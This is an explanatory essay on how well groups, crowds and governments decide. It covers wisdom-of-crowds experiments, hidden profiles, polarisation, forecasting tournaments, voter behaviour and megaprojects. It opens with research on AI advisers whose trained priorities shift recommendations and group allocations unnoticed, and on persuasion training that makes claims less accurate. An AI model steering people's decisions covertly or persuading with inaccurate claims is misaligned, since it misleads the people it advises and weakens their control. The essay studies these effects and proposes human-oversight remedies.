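Park tested AI systems' advice on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is rising but still legal, and the firm can either keep producing or stop to find the cause. Park asked each system for its recommendation 50 times, then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis to see whether the majority recommendation changed. Before it was trained to follow instructions and its developers' values, one version of Meta's Llama model favoured the more cautious option in 10 of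 the 20 dilemmas, and pressure reversed its advice in 20 of 30 tests. After that training, it favoured caution in 19 dilemmas and reversed its advice in 5 of 57 tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed its advice in 1 of 60 tests, and GPT-5 mini in 15 of 60.

Park also calculates how far a system would have to move from its usual advice. If it recommends an option with probability *p*, the distance to an even split is

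½ ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))),

using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The distance is 0.51 when *p* is 0.9 but 1.61 when *p* is 0.99, so a system that nearly always gives the same advice is much harder to shift than one that usually does.

Many people would be glad that an adviser refuses to trade food safety for profit, but training also changed priorities on which reasonable people differ. When Park asked Llama to rank five groups with a stake in a company's decisions, the untrained version put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers 8 per cent. After training, it put shareholders first 28 per cent of the time and customers 42 per cent. A town that used such a system to rank homes and warehouses might adopt the priorities of the company that trained it without noticing.

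Park tested only the advice, but *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI mediator can change what people decide. In the study, 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. A shift of that size in the town's £60 million flood budget would move £3.3 million. Participants still preferred discussions with AI and trusted the process more. Many said it was more inclusive, although participation in the transcripts was no more equal.

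Those facilitators were meant to help the group, not to push an opinion. An AI system that tries to persuade may have much more influence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) that conversations with AI could shift people's political opinions. Training the systems to persuade made them more persuasive but tended to make their claims less accurate. A good adviser should be able to convince a council that its flood estimate is wrong, so persuasion is not always harmful. But the council can't assume that an argument is sound just because it is convincing.

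### Keeping the decision in human hands

One remedy is to consult several advisers who compete. Park cites work by Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole on organisations that rely on advocates. Each advocate presents information selectively, but opposing advocates have a reason to expose what the others leave out. The town could have one AI system argue for the lower wall and another for the buyout, and let the council question both.

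Buying the two systems from different companies would not by itself produce a debate. Without added pressure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same option every time in all 20 of Park's dilemmas. A council that asked both for neutral advice could mistake agreement that comes from shared training priorities for independent confirmation. Instructing them to argue opposite sides would help more, though Park's results suggest that some systems would tend not to argue certain positions.

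Officials could also require the systems to disclose their reasons, as Schmidt proposes. Disclosure works well for claims that someone can check. If the system estimates that the lower wall would prevent £120 million of damage, it can supply the river data and the calculation for an independent engineer to repeat. Disclosure is less useful against a persuasive argument about values, and it would not necessarily have exposed the shift in the charity experiment. Parisi and colleagues found that shift by comparing many groups, and a person reading one group's conversation could easily have missed it. Governments would therefore need to publish their systems' recommendations across many decisions, with the reasons for each.

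The council could also write down a provisional decision and its reasons before seeing any AI advice, then read the advice and explain any change. Over time, the record would show how often the advice changes the council's decisions and whether those changes tend to go in the same direction. Councillors who know that advice is coming may put little work into the first vote, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. To prevent this, the town could randomly select a few lower-stakes decisions each year and provide no AI advice on them. Some of those decisions would probably be worse, but the council would keep some practice at governing without the AI system. Córdova and colleagues similarly worry that groups used to their facilitator's help might lose the ability to organise a discussion themselves.

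## How groups and crowds perform in experiments

How much a town would gain from AI advice depends partly on how well its people decide without it. Psychologists have studied group decisions for more than a century, mostly by giving groups questions with known answers. Groups usually do better than their average member and sometimes better than their best member, but they can do much worse than one person who has all the facts.

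### From Galton's ox to trivia questions

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after a butcher had dressed it. The statistician Francis Galton studied the entry cards and reported the next year that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found that the median of the 787 guesses was 1,208 pounds and the true weight 1,197. The mean guess was exactly right, although about half the entrants had missed by 35 pounds or more.

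Galton thought the average entrant could judge an ox's weight about as well as the average voter can judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most entrants were probably butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle. If he was right, the contest shows how well a crowd of experts can estimate.

Students in Zurich did worse on less familiar questions. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 of them how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. The answer was 198, but their mean guess was 838, because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which is less affected by very large numbers, was 174. (The geometric mean of two guesses is the square root of their product, so for 10 and 1,000 it is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505.) Over six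 questions, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than a student's own first guess only 21 per cent of the time, while the geometric mean was closer 77 per cent of the time. Anyone using a crowd's guesses must therefore choose the right kind of average before knowing the answer.

*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* describes a much larger test, with more than 500,000 responses to 1,000 questions on 50 topics. The crowd did better than the average individual overall, but its advantage varied widely between questions.

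### Seeing other people's answers

The Zurich students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times, earning money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing for the rest. Seeing other answers made their guesses much more alike and made them more confident, but it didn't significantly reduce the group's error. A government whose advisers had seen each other's answers might take their agreement as a sign that they were right.

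*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls this result surprising because earlier experiments had found that people became more accurate after seeing others' estimates or arguments. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Lorenz and his colleagues. They put more than 1,300 people into online groups and asked for estimates such as the number of calories in a meal. People could revise their guesses after seeing those of their contacts. In decentralised groups, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the average guess became more accurate. In centralised groups, where everyone saw the guess of one central person, the average often got worse.

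The decentralised groups improved because people with better guesses tended to change them less. Suppose three residents estimate flood damage at £90 million, £120 million and £150 million, and the true figure is £90 million. Their average is £120 million. If each moves halfway towards it, the guesses become 105, 120 and 135, and the average stays at 120. But if the first resident is fairly sure of her answer and moves only a tenth of the way, the guesses become 93, 120 and 135, and the average falls to 116.

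The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Nobody in the Zurich groups had a central position, so by Becker's theory the groups should have improved, and their collective error did fall slightly. With only 12 groups, Lorenz and his colleagues could easily have missed a modest gain. The loss of diversity was also less harmful than it sounds. By the diversity prediction theorem, if guesses move closer together and the crowd's error stays the same, the individuals' average squared error must have fallen, so the students learned from one another even if the crowd's estimate did not improve.

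The spread of the first guesses matters as well. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and Becker. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 80, and the tenth adds a zero by mistake and guesses 1,000. The plain average is 172. If the group instead gives a third of the weight to one member picked at random and two-thirds to the average, nine times out of ten the result is

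⅓ × 80 + ⅔ × 172 ≈ 141,

which is closer to the truth. When a few guesses are wildly high, a dominant member can protect the group from them. When guesses are spread evenly around the truth, a dominant member only adds his own error. The reanalysis found this pattern in the real groups too, so no single way of sharing answers is best for every question.

### Averaging small discussions

In these experiments people mostly exchanged numbers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, let people talk. They asked a live audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute per question to agree on an answer. Finally, everyone answered alone again.

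The researchers analysed the answers of 1,400 people in 280 complete groups. The average of four group answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. When people reconsidered questions they had not discussed, the crowd's error fell by less than 3 per cent, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement. In a later laboratory experiment with 100 people, the average of four group answers was again more accurate than the average of the whole audience.

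Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so much of the groups' remaining error cancelled out when the researchers averaged their answers. The town could do the same by seating residents at separate tables and averaging the tables' estimates of flood damage, instead of holding one large meeting where a single mistake could spread to everyone. Unlike the trivia questions, however, a flood estimate might give some residents a reason to mislead their table.

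### The hidden profile

Averaging fails when each person lacks the facts that would change the answer. Suppose Ahmed, Beth and Carol must choose between two firms, Ames and Brook, to build a river wall. Five equally important facts bear on the choice.

| Fact | Ahmed | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brook is cheaper | knows | knows | knows |
| Brook can start sooner | knows | knows | knows |
| Ames offers a longer guarantee | knows | – | – |
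| Ames has worked on this river before | – | knows | – |
| Ames has had fewer leaks | – | – | knows |

Each councillor knows two facts in favour of Brook and one in favour of Ames, so all three would vote for Brook. Together they know three facts in favour of Ames. The choice is a hidden profile, like the tasks in the tests of AI facilitators. The pattern of facts follows an example about a criminal suspect in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*. The jury theorem would not apply to a larger council with the same pattern of knowledge, which would make the same mistake because its members' errors would have a common cause.

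Discussion may not solve the problem, because facts that everyone knows have more chances to come up than facts only one person knows. If each of the three councillors has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. A fact known to only one comes up half the time, so all three facts about Ames, each known to a single councillor, come up only one time in eight.

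Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups pool information that only some members hold. They asked 228 students, in groups of four, to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read all the information, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When each member saw only two of the best candidate's good points, 18 per cent of 38 groups chose him. In one version of the divided task, support for the best candidate fell from 25 to 20 per cent after discussion, while support for the candidate who had been most popular beforehand rose from 61 to 75 per cent. The students knew that other members might hold different information.

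The result has held up well. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. They found that groups whose members each had only some of the facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members had all of them, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group decision-making task*. In the experiment described in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups chose the worse option even though their members had the same goals and a financial reason to get the answer right.

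Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that groups made better decisions when members brought up facts that not everyone knew, but not when they repeated facts everyone already knew. A chair can therefore help by asking what each person knows before asking what anyone prefers. This may not be enough, since people tend to play down new facts that count against a choice they have already made.

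These experiments show how badly discussion can fail, but not how often it does, because researchers design the task so that everybody starts out misled. If each councillor had known one of Brook's advantages and two of Ames's, they would all have chosen correctly before any discussion.

### Problems with a demonstrable answer

Groups do best when a member who finds the right answer can prove it to the others. A standard example is the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick E alone, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but no letter behind the 4 could.

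David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this puzzle to 143 students in 1998. Nine per cent of students working alone solved it, compared with about three-quarters of groups of five or six. Some groups found the answer even though none of their members had found it alone, so these groups did more than defer to their best member.

Patrick Laughlin and colleagues set a harder test in 2006 with 760 students, who had to work out which digit each of ten letters stood for by proposing sums and seeing the answers. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working separately. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals.

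Without such a proof, groups tend to choose the option that was most popular at the start. In 52 of the 56 groups that Stasser and Titus studied, the winning candidate had started with the most support or tied for the most. Confidence can also mislead people, since a less able person who sounds sure can lead a more able one to a worse decision. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* discusses experiments in which pairs made visual judgements. Partners of similar ability did better together than the better one did alone, but partners of very different ability did worse.

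### Group polarisation

When members of a group already lean the same way, discussion tends to make them lean further. Psychologists call this group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put residents of liberal Boulder, Colorado, and conservative Colorado Springs into small groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Judging by members' private answers afterwards, the Boulder groups had mostly become more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of each group also disagreed less with one another.

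Polarisation is not always a mistake. Stasser and Titus describe a group of three people who each know five arguments for option A and four for option B. They all know the same four arguments for B. They also share four of the arguments for A, but each knows a fifth that the others don't. By talking, they learn that there are seven arguments for A and still only four for B, so they ought to become more confident in A. But a group with one-sided members may hear a one-sided sample of the arguments and treat it as complete. People also like to fit in, and may move towards a view because the group approves of it.

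Partisan groups don't always get worse, either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which social influence made people more accurate on politically charged factual questions and reduced polarisation. The participants exchanged only numerical estimates, and some were closer to the right answers than others.

### Citizens who deliberate

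The political scientist James Fishkin tries to prevent polarisation by bringing together a mix of people and giving them balanced information. In September 2019 his team brought 523 registered voters, chosen to resemble the American electorate, to a resort near Dallas for a long-weekend event called America in One Room. They read briefing papers that advisers from both parties had checked, talked in small groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts and politicians on five subjects, including immigration and health care. Both the participants and another 844 people who stayed at home answered the same surveys.

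Opinions changed substantially, often towards the other party's position. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Supporters of the two parties also came to dislike each other less. The comparison with the people at home makes it unlikely that news events caused these changes, but it doesn't show how much was due to discussion rather than the briefing papers, the experts or a friendly weekend away.

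Fishkin and his colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later. The participants differed from the other group in how they meant to vote and how they said they had voted. The researchers attribute this to the participants' greater interest in politics. That is a lasting effect on engagement, but it doesn't show that all the opinions people formed in Dallas persisted through a year of ordinary campaigning.

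Whether the new opinions were better is harder to judge. Immigration policy has no known correct answer to compare them with, and the Zurich students showed that agreement between former opponents isn't evidence that they are right. Whoever writes the briefing papers also has some influence on the opinions people form. A defender of deliberation can argue that participants heard more of the relevant facts and opposing arguments than they would have at home, and that opinions formed this way deserve more weight. But a reader who distrusts the procedure has little other evidence that the opinions improved.

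### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasts of political events can eventually be checked against what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting them from experts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 academics, advisers and commentators estimated the probability of events such as a government falling or a war breaking out. On average they did little better than if they had given every outcome the same probability, and specialists did no better than well-informed people from other fields. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat nearly all of them. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

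The average hides a lot of variation, which Tetlock later tried to use. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which university teams forecast hundreds of world events. Forecasters earned scores based on squared error, with lower scores being better. Someone who gave an event an 80 per cent chance scored (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happened and 0.8² = 0.64 if it didn't. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's entry, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned many of them to different ways of working.

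Under an hour of training in probability improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent, depending on the year. Among other things, the training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened before. Volunteers who worked in online teams were about 23 per cent more accurate than those who worked alone. After the first year, the project put the best 2 per cent of forecasters into elite teams. Most of these "superforecasters" did not slip back towards the average, as would be expected if they had merely been lucky. But they also had keener colleagues, so selection alone doesn't explain their later success.

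The project then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated often. It also pushed the average away from 50 per cent. If five people each give an event a 70 per cent chance, but each has a different piece of evidence for it, the true chance given all the evidence is higher than 70. One formula for this replaces the average *p* with

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

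With *p* = 0.7 and *a* = 2, the forecast becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. This partly solves the hidden profile problem, but only if people hold different evidence. If all five read the same newspaper article, the adjustment makes the group overconfident.

According to Tetlock, these methods together beat the tournament's official benchmark, a simple average of ordinary volunteers' forecasts, by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. The agency then dropped the rival teams. This is the best evidence that people can become much better at hard collective judgements without handing them to a machine. It also supports the complaint that organisations neglect easy improvements, since the training took less than an hour.

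Most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year, whereas a river wall lasts for decades. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can therefore improve long-range forecasts, but the forecasters could not have been sure in advance which questions it would help with.

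### What the experiments leave out

Most of these studies gave people a clear question and nothing to lose by being honest. Councils rarely work under those conditions. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* notes that researchers have generally given laboratory groups more information than such groups would have in real life. Real groups may have to find the facts, or may not realise that any are missing. But they can also take more than a minute over a decision, send someone to check, and meet again the next week.

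Power affects what people are willing to say. Strangers in a laboratory can contradict each other freely, but a junior engineer who knows that Ames has the better record may keep quiet once her manager has praised Brook. Higher stakes might make her more willing to speak up or more afraid of being wrong. The experiments with cash prizes provide little evidence about which is more likely, because the sums were small and nobody's career depended on the answer.

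Even small rewards can harm a group's decisions if they reward the wrong thing. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* reports an experiment in which people who were paid for their own accuracy moved towards the group's average. This made sense for each of them but reduced the diversity that the group needed. People who were paid for the group's accuracy kept more of their differences, and the group did better. Politicians and officials are usually rewarded in the first way, since a forecaster who is wrong along with everyone else seldom loses her job.

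Conflicts of interest are harder to fix, because better discussion rules won't draw out a fact that someone wants to hide. Ahmed may know about the longer guarantee and say nothing because his brother works for Brook. But a rule that makes councillors declare their interests might keep him out of the vote.

Many political questions also have no agreed answer for scoring a group's decision. Stasser and Titus called one candidate the best only because he had the most qualities that students had rated as desirable. Other students might have valued different qualities, and by their standards the groups that "failed" would have chosen well.

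## How voters and governments perform in practice

Elections, budgets and death rates show how people decide outside experiments, when the results matter. The record includes serious failures and some remarkable successes.

### What voters believe about the economy

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters' mistakes about economics are mostly in the same direction. His evidence is a 1996 survey in which 1,510 ordinary Americans and 250 economists answered the same questions. In *Straight Talk About Economic Literacy*, he sorts their disagreements into four biases. Compared with economists, the public underrates the benefits of dealing with foreigners, treats lost jobs as a pure loss to the economy, distrusts markets, and thinks conditions are getting worse. Asked why petrol prices had risen, 89 per cent of economists chose supply and demand, while 74 per cent of the public chose oil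 companies' pursuit of profit.

Errors in the same direction don't cancel out in a large electorate, just as they didn't among the councillors who had watched the same flood footage.

In *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (2002), Caplan concludes that self-interest, such as economists' comfortable jobs, is not the whole reason they disagree with the public about economics. Their politics don't explain the gap either, since it widened slightly when he controlled for ideology and party. Controlling for education narrowed the gap, but it remained large.

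A later comparison by Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, described by the Richmond Fed, found that economists and the public differed by an average of 35 percentage points over 19 questions. Some of that gap may reflect different assumptions. Offsetting Behaviour's *Why we cannot have nice things* (2013) gives the example of carbon taxes, which economists prefer to fuel-efficiency rules for cars. Economists tend to assume that the government will give the revenue back, but much of the public doubts it. Those doubts aren't a mistake in economics. But distrust can't explain every answer. Foreign aid takes about 1 per cent of the US federal budget, so people who call it a serious drain on the economy are wrong about its size.

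Economists' views are also an imperfect standard for judging voters. Few economists in the 1996 survey worried about companies sending jobs abroad. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to competition from Chinese imports. The losses were heavy in particular towns, so the public's fear was better founded than most economists thought.

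Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2023), in *Analytical Democratic Theory*, argue that the literature on incompetent citizens relies on outdated and erroneous claims about cognitive bias. Caplan's survey is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it records people's beliefs rather than a laboratory effect. But it doesn't show what governments do in response to those beliefs. For example, the United States kept giving foreign aid even though most of the public thought it harmed the economy.

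### Paying before or after the flood

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per resident gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, and on average each extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and emergency planning, won no measurable support.

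Preparedness was much the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that 1 per cent more of it over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was

0.00105 × $47 billion ≈ $49.4 million,

or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Counting later cycles too, with deductions for interest and wear, brings the figure to about $15. This is an average, and if governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next project would save less. Even so, in the cycle that ended with the 2004 election the government spent only about 5 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief.

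In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) found that a large majority of the Americans they surveyed wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. The samples were not random, but real votes also suggest that voters support prevention, since local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as measures on other subjects.

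The two studies are compatible. Survey respondents learn from the question what a candidate has spent on prevention. In real life, the news covers relief but not a reinforced riverbank, and voters can't reward spending they never hear about. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, which gives legislators another reason to neglect prevention.

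The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If voters don't want prevention, giving them less influence might produce more of it. If they want it but can't tell who provides it, the town could use tax bills to show what the council spent on the river wall and how much engineers expect it to save.

### The sharks of 1916

In a more famous study, Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters punish politicians for bad luck. Sharks killed four people in New Jersey in the summer of 1916. Achen and Bartels estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the state's four beach counties by about 3 percentage points that November.

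In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, Fowler and Hall (2017) gathered data on all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. In their main comparison, the president's party did half a percentage point worse in the county where an attack happened, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. They then applied the New Jersey method to nearly 600 cases in which a state held an election without a shark attack. In 32 per cent of these cases, the coastal counties seemed to show an effect at least as large as the one in New Jersey.

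In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018), Achen and Bartels reply that they never claimed sharks matter in general, and that 1916 was unlike most attacks because the resorts were three-quarters empty in high season and people explicitly blamed Wilson. This answers the count of 97 attacks well, but it is less convincing against the evidence from elections without sharks. If voting in coastal and inland counties often diverges by 3 points for other reasons, one such gap is poor evidence for any particular cause. Achen and Bartels also offer broader evidence from droughts and wet spells over the twentieth century, for which they say voters punished incumbents most of the time. However, Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage itself had no significant effect on the president's vote.

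Even a real effect might not be irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that events outside a politician's control change what voters can learn about him. Suppose 60 per cent of town councils are competent, but nobody can tell which in a dry year. When a flood comes, a competent council responds well 80 per cent of the time and an incompetent one 30 per cent of the time. After a bad response, the chance that the council is competent falls to

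(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.30.

Sensible residents would vote that council out. Across many towns, 40 per cent of councils would then lose office after a flood, even though no residents blamed them for the rain.

### Large projects

Governments can also choose a sound policy and deliver it badly. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, who has collected records of large projects for decades, reports that nine in ten go over budget and that overruns have not shrunk in 70 years. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), which covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries, reports an average overrun of 44.7 per cent for rail. The Sydney Opera House went 1,400 per cent over budget. Private projects overrun too, and the Channel Tunnel cost 80 per cent more than planned.

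*The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) reports that, on average, projects cost 1.39 times the estimate and delivered 0.9 times the expected benefit. If the riverside town's schemes followed those averages, each would cost about £83 million instead of £60 million. The lower wall would prevent £108 million of damage and still be worth building, but the high wall would prevent only £81 million and lose money.

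Projects also run late. Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) that, of more than 16,000 projects, 8.5 per cent met their targets for both cost and time, and 0.5 per cent also met their targets for benefits. Nearly half kept to their budgets, however, so the finding that nine in ten go over budget does not apply to every kind of project.

*Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls in Urban Rail and Other Infrastructure* (2013) argues that Flyvbjerg's samples probably understate the problem because they include only projects with obtainable data. That is plausible, since managers have more reason to hide bad results than good ones, but nobody can confirm it without the missing records. Other researchers, including Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the decision to build, when the design may still be a sketch. If the town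 later adds a footbridge to its wall, the extra cost counts as an overrun, although residents get a footbridge. Overruns are much smaller when researchers measure from the signing of the contract.

Flyvbjerg's starting point is better for judging a collective decision, because politicians relied on the early estimate when they committed the money. An overrun shows that the forecast was wrong, but the project may still have been worth its final cost. Private firms make the same mistakes, so the figures are not a reason to take such decisions away from governments in particular.

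### Growth, famine and health

Comparing democracies with other systems of government helps show whether the alternatives do better, which a list of democracies' mistakes can't. Between 1960 and 2010, average income per person was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere. That gap may make democracy look better than it is, because rich countries may be democratic for reasons unrelated to how well voters choose.

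In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate democracy's effect on economic growth in 175 countries. They controlled for each country's fixed characteristics and recent economic history. The history matters because dictatorships tend to collapse in recessions, so a new democracy often starts in a slump it didn't cause. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer after five or six years, but that after 25 years they are about 20 per cent richer than they would otherwise have been.

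The researchers found similar effects with two other methods. One gave more weight to undemocratic countries that resembled those about to democratise. The other used regional waves of democratisation, since a country is more likely to become democratic when its neighbours do. This second method works only if the neighbours' upheavals don't affect the country's growth in some other way, such as through trade.

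Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) notes that this explains little of the raw gap. A 20 per cent gain would raise $2,074 to $2,489, closing about 7 per cent of the distance to $8,149. Spread over 25 years, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. An earlier review by John Gerring and colleagues put democracy's net effect on growth at "negative or null". The benefit is modest and disputed, but neither result suggests that ignorant voters ruin economies. Both results compare elected governments with real unelected ones, which rarely resemble rule by Plato's philosophers or by a well-designed AI system.

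The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever suffered a famine. Governments can usually prevent famine by giving hungry people food or paid work, and a government that faces elections and hostile newspapers has a strong reason to act. Famine is the most favourable case for the argument that democracies correct their mistakes, because starvation is quick and visible. In China, by contrast, a famine killed perhaps 30 million people between 1958 and 1961. Local officials who feared punishment had exaggerated their harvests, and Sen notes that the central government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

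Critics of Amartya Sen's claim that functioning democracies don't have famines cite food crises under elected governments, such as Niger's in 2005. The dispute depends partly on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. Sen himself stressed a more serious limit, which is that Indian voters and newspapers reacted to sudden starvation but tolerated constant undernourishment. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, the extra deaths in India every eight years or so outnumbered the deaths in China's famine.

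The evidence on health is mixed as well. Masayuki Kudamatsu compared babies born to the same African mothers before and after their countries became democratic, and in 2012 reported that infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 12 per cent of the average. But a worldwide study by Michael Ross in 2006 found that democracy had little or no effect on child deaths. Ross showed that earlier studies had made democracy look better than it was because they often left out dictatorships with good health records, whose governments had not published the economic data the researchers needed.

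### The ozone layer and the climate

The clearest success of global collective decision-making concerns CFCs, cheap gases once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers disputed the theory, but many consumers stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and the United States and a few other countries banned most of them.

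In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their research station had fallen by more than a third. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors. In 1987, before researchers had firmly established the cause, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

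Under the treaty, expert panels reviewed the evidence, and members could tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries got extra time and money to make the change. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so manufacturers gained little by moving there.

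Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls. According to a 2023 United Nations assessment, ozone should recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2018, however, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

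Many of the same governments have made far slower progress on climate change than on ozone. They signed a climate treaty in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 per cent. Their efforts have had some effect. In 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme projected about 2.8 °C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3 to 3.5 °C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015.

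Ozone depletion and climate change differ more than the people who faced them. A small number of companies made CFCs and could develop substitutes, while fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy. The United States also had a stronger incentive to cut CFCs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in 2007 that American officials had estimated that cutting them would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. Estimates for the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty put US costs well above US benefits.

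### Why lists of disasters mislead

A single case can mislead people about how well governments cooperate, since climate policy alone suggests they can't and ozone alone makes cooperation look far too easy. Most collections of cases overrepresent disasters. Suppose a government makes 10,000 decisions and 100 end in disaster. If journalists and historians describe 90 of the disasters and 10 of the other decisions, 90 per cent of the decisions people read about are disasters, although the true rate is 1 per cent. Successful prevention is especially easy to miss, because nobody can identify the people who would have got skin cancer without ozone protection. Government software scandals are a similarly skewed sample.

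Even a complete count would mean little without a comparison on equally hard tasks. Suppose a council and a private company each take on 100 projects. The council succeeds in 36 of 90 hard projects and 9 of 10 easy ones, for a total of 45. The company succeeds in 3 of 10 hard projects and 72 of 90 easy ones, for a total of 75. The company's total is much higher because most of its projects were easy, even though the council had a higher success rate on both hard projects (40 per cent against 30) and easy ones (90 per cent against 80). Governments often get the problems that families and firms could not solve, so this distortion is likely to be common.

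### What a better-informed decider would change

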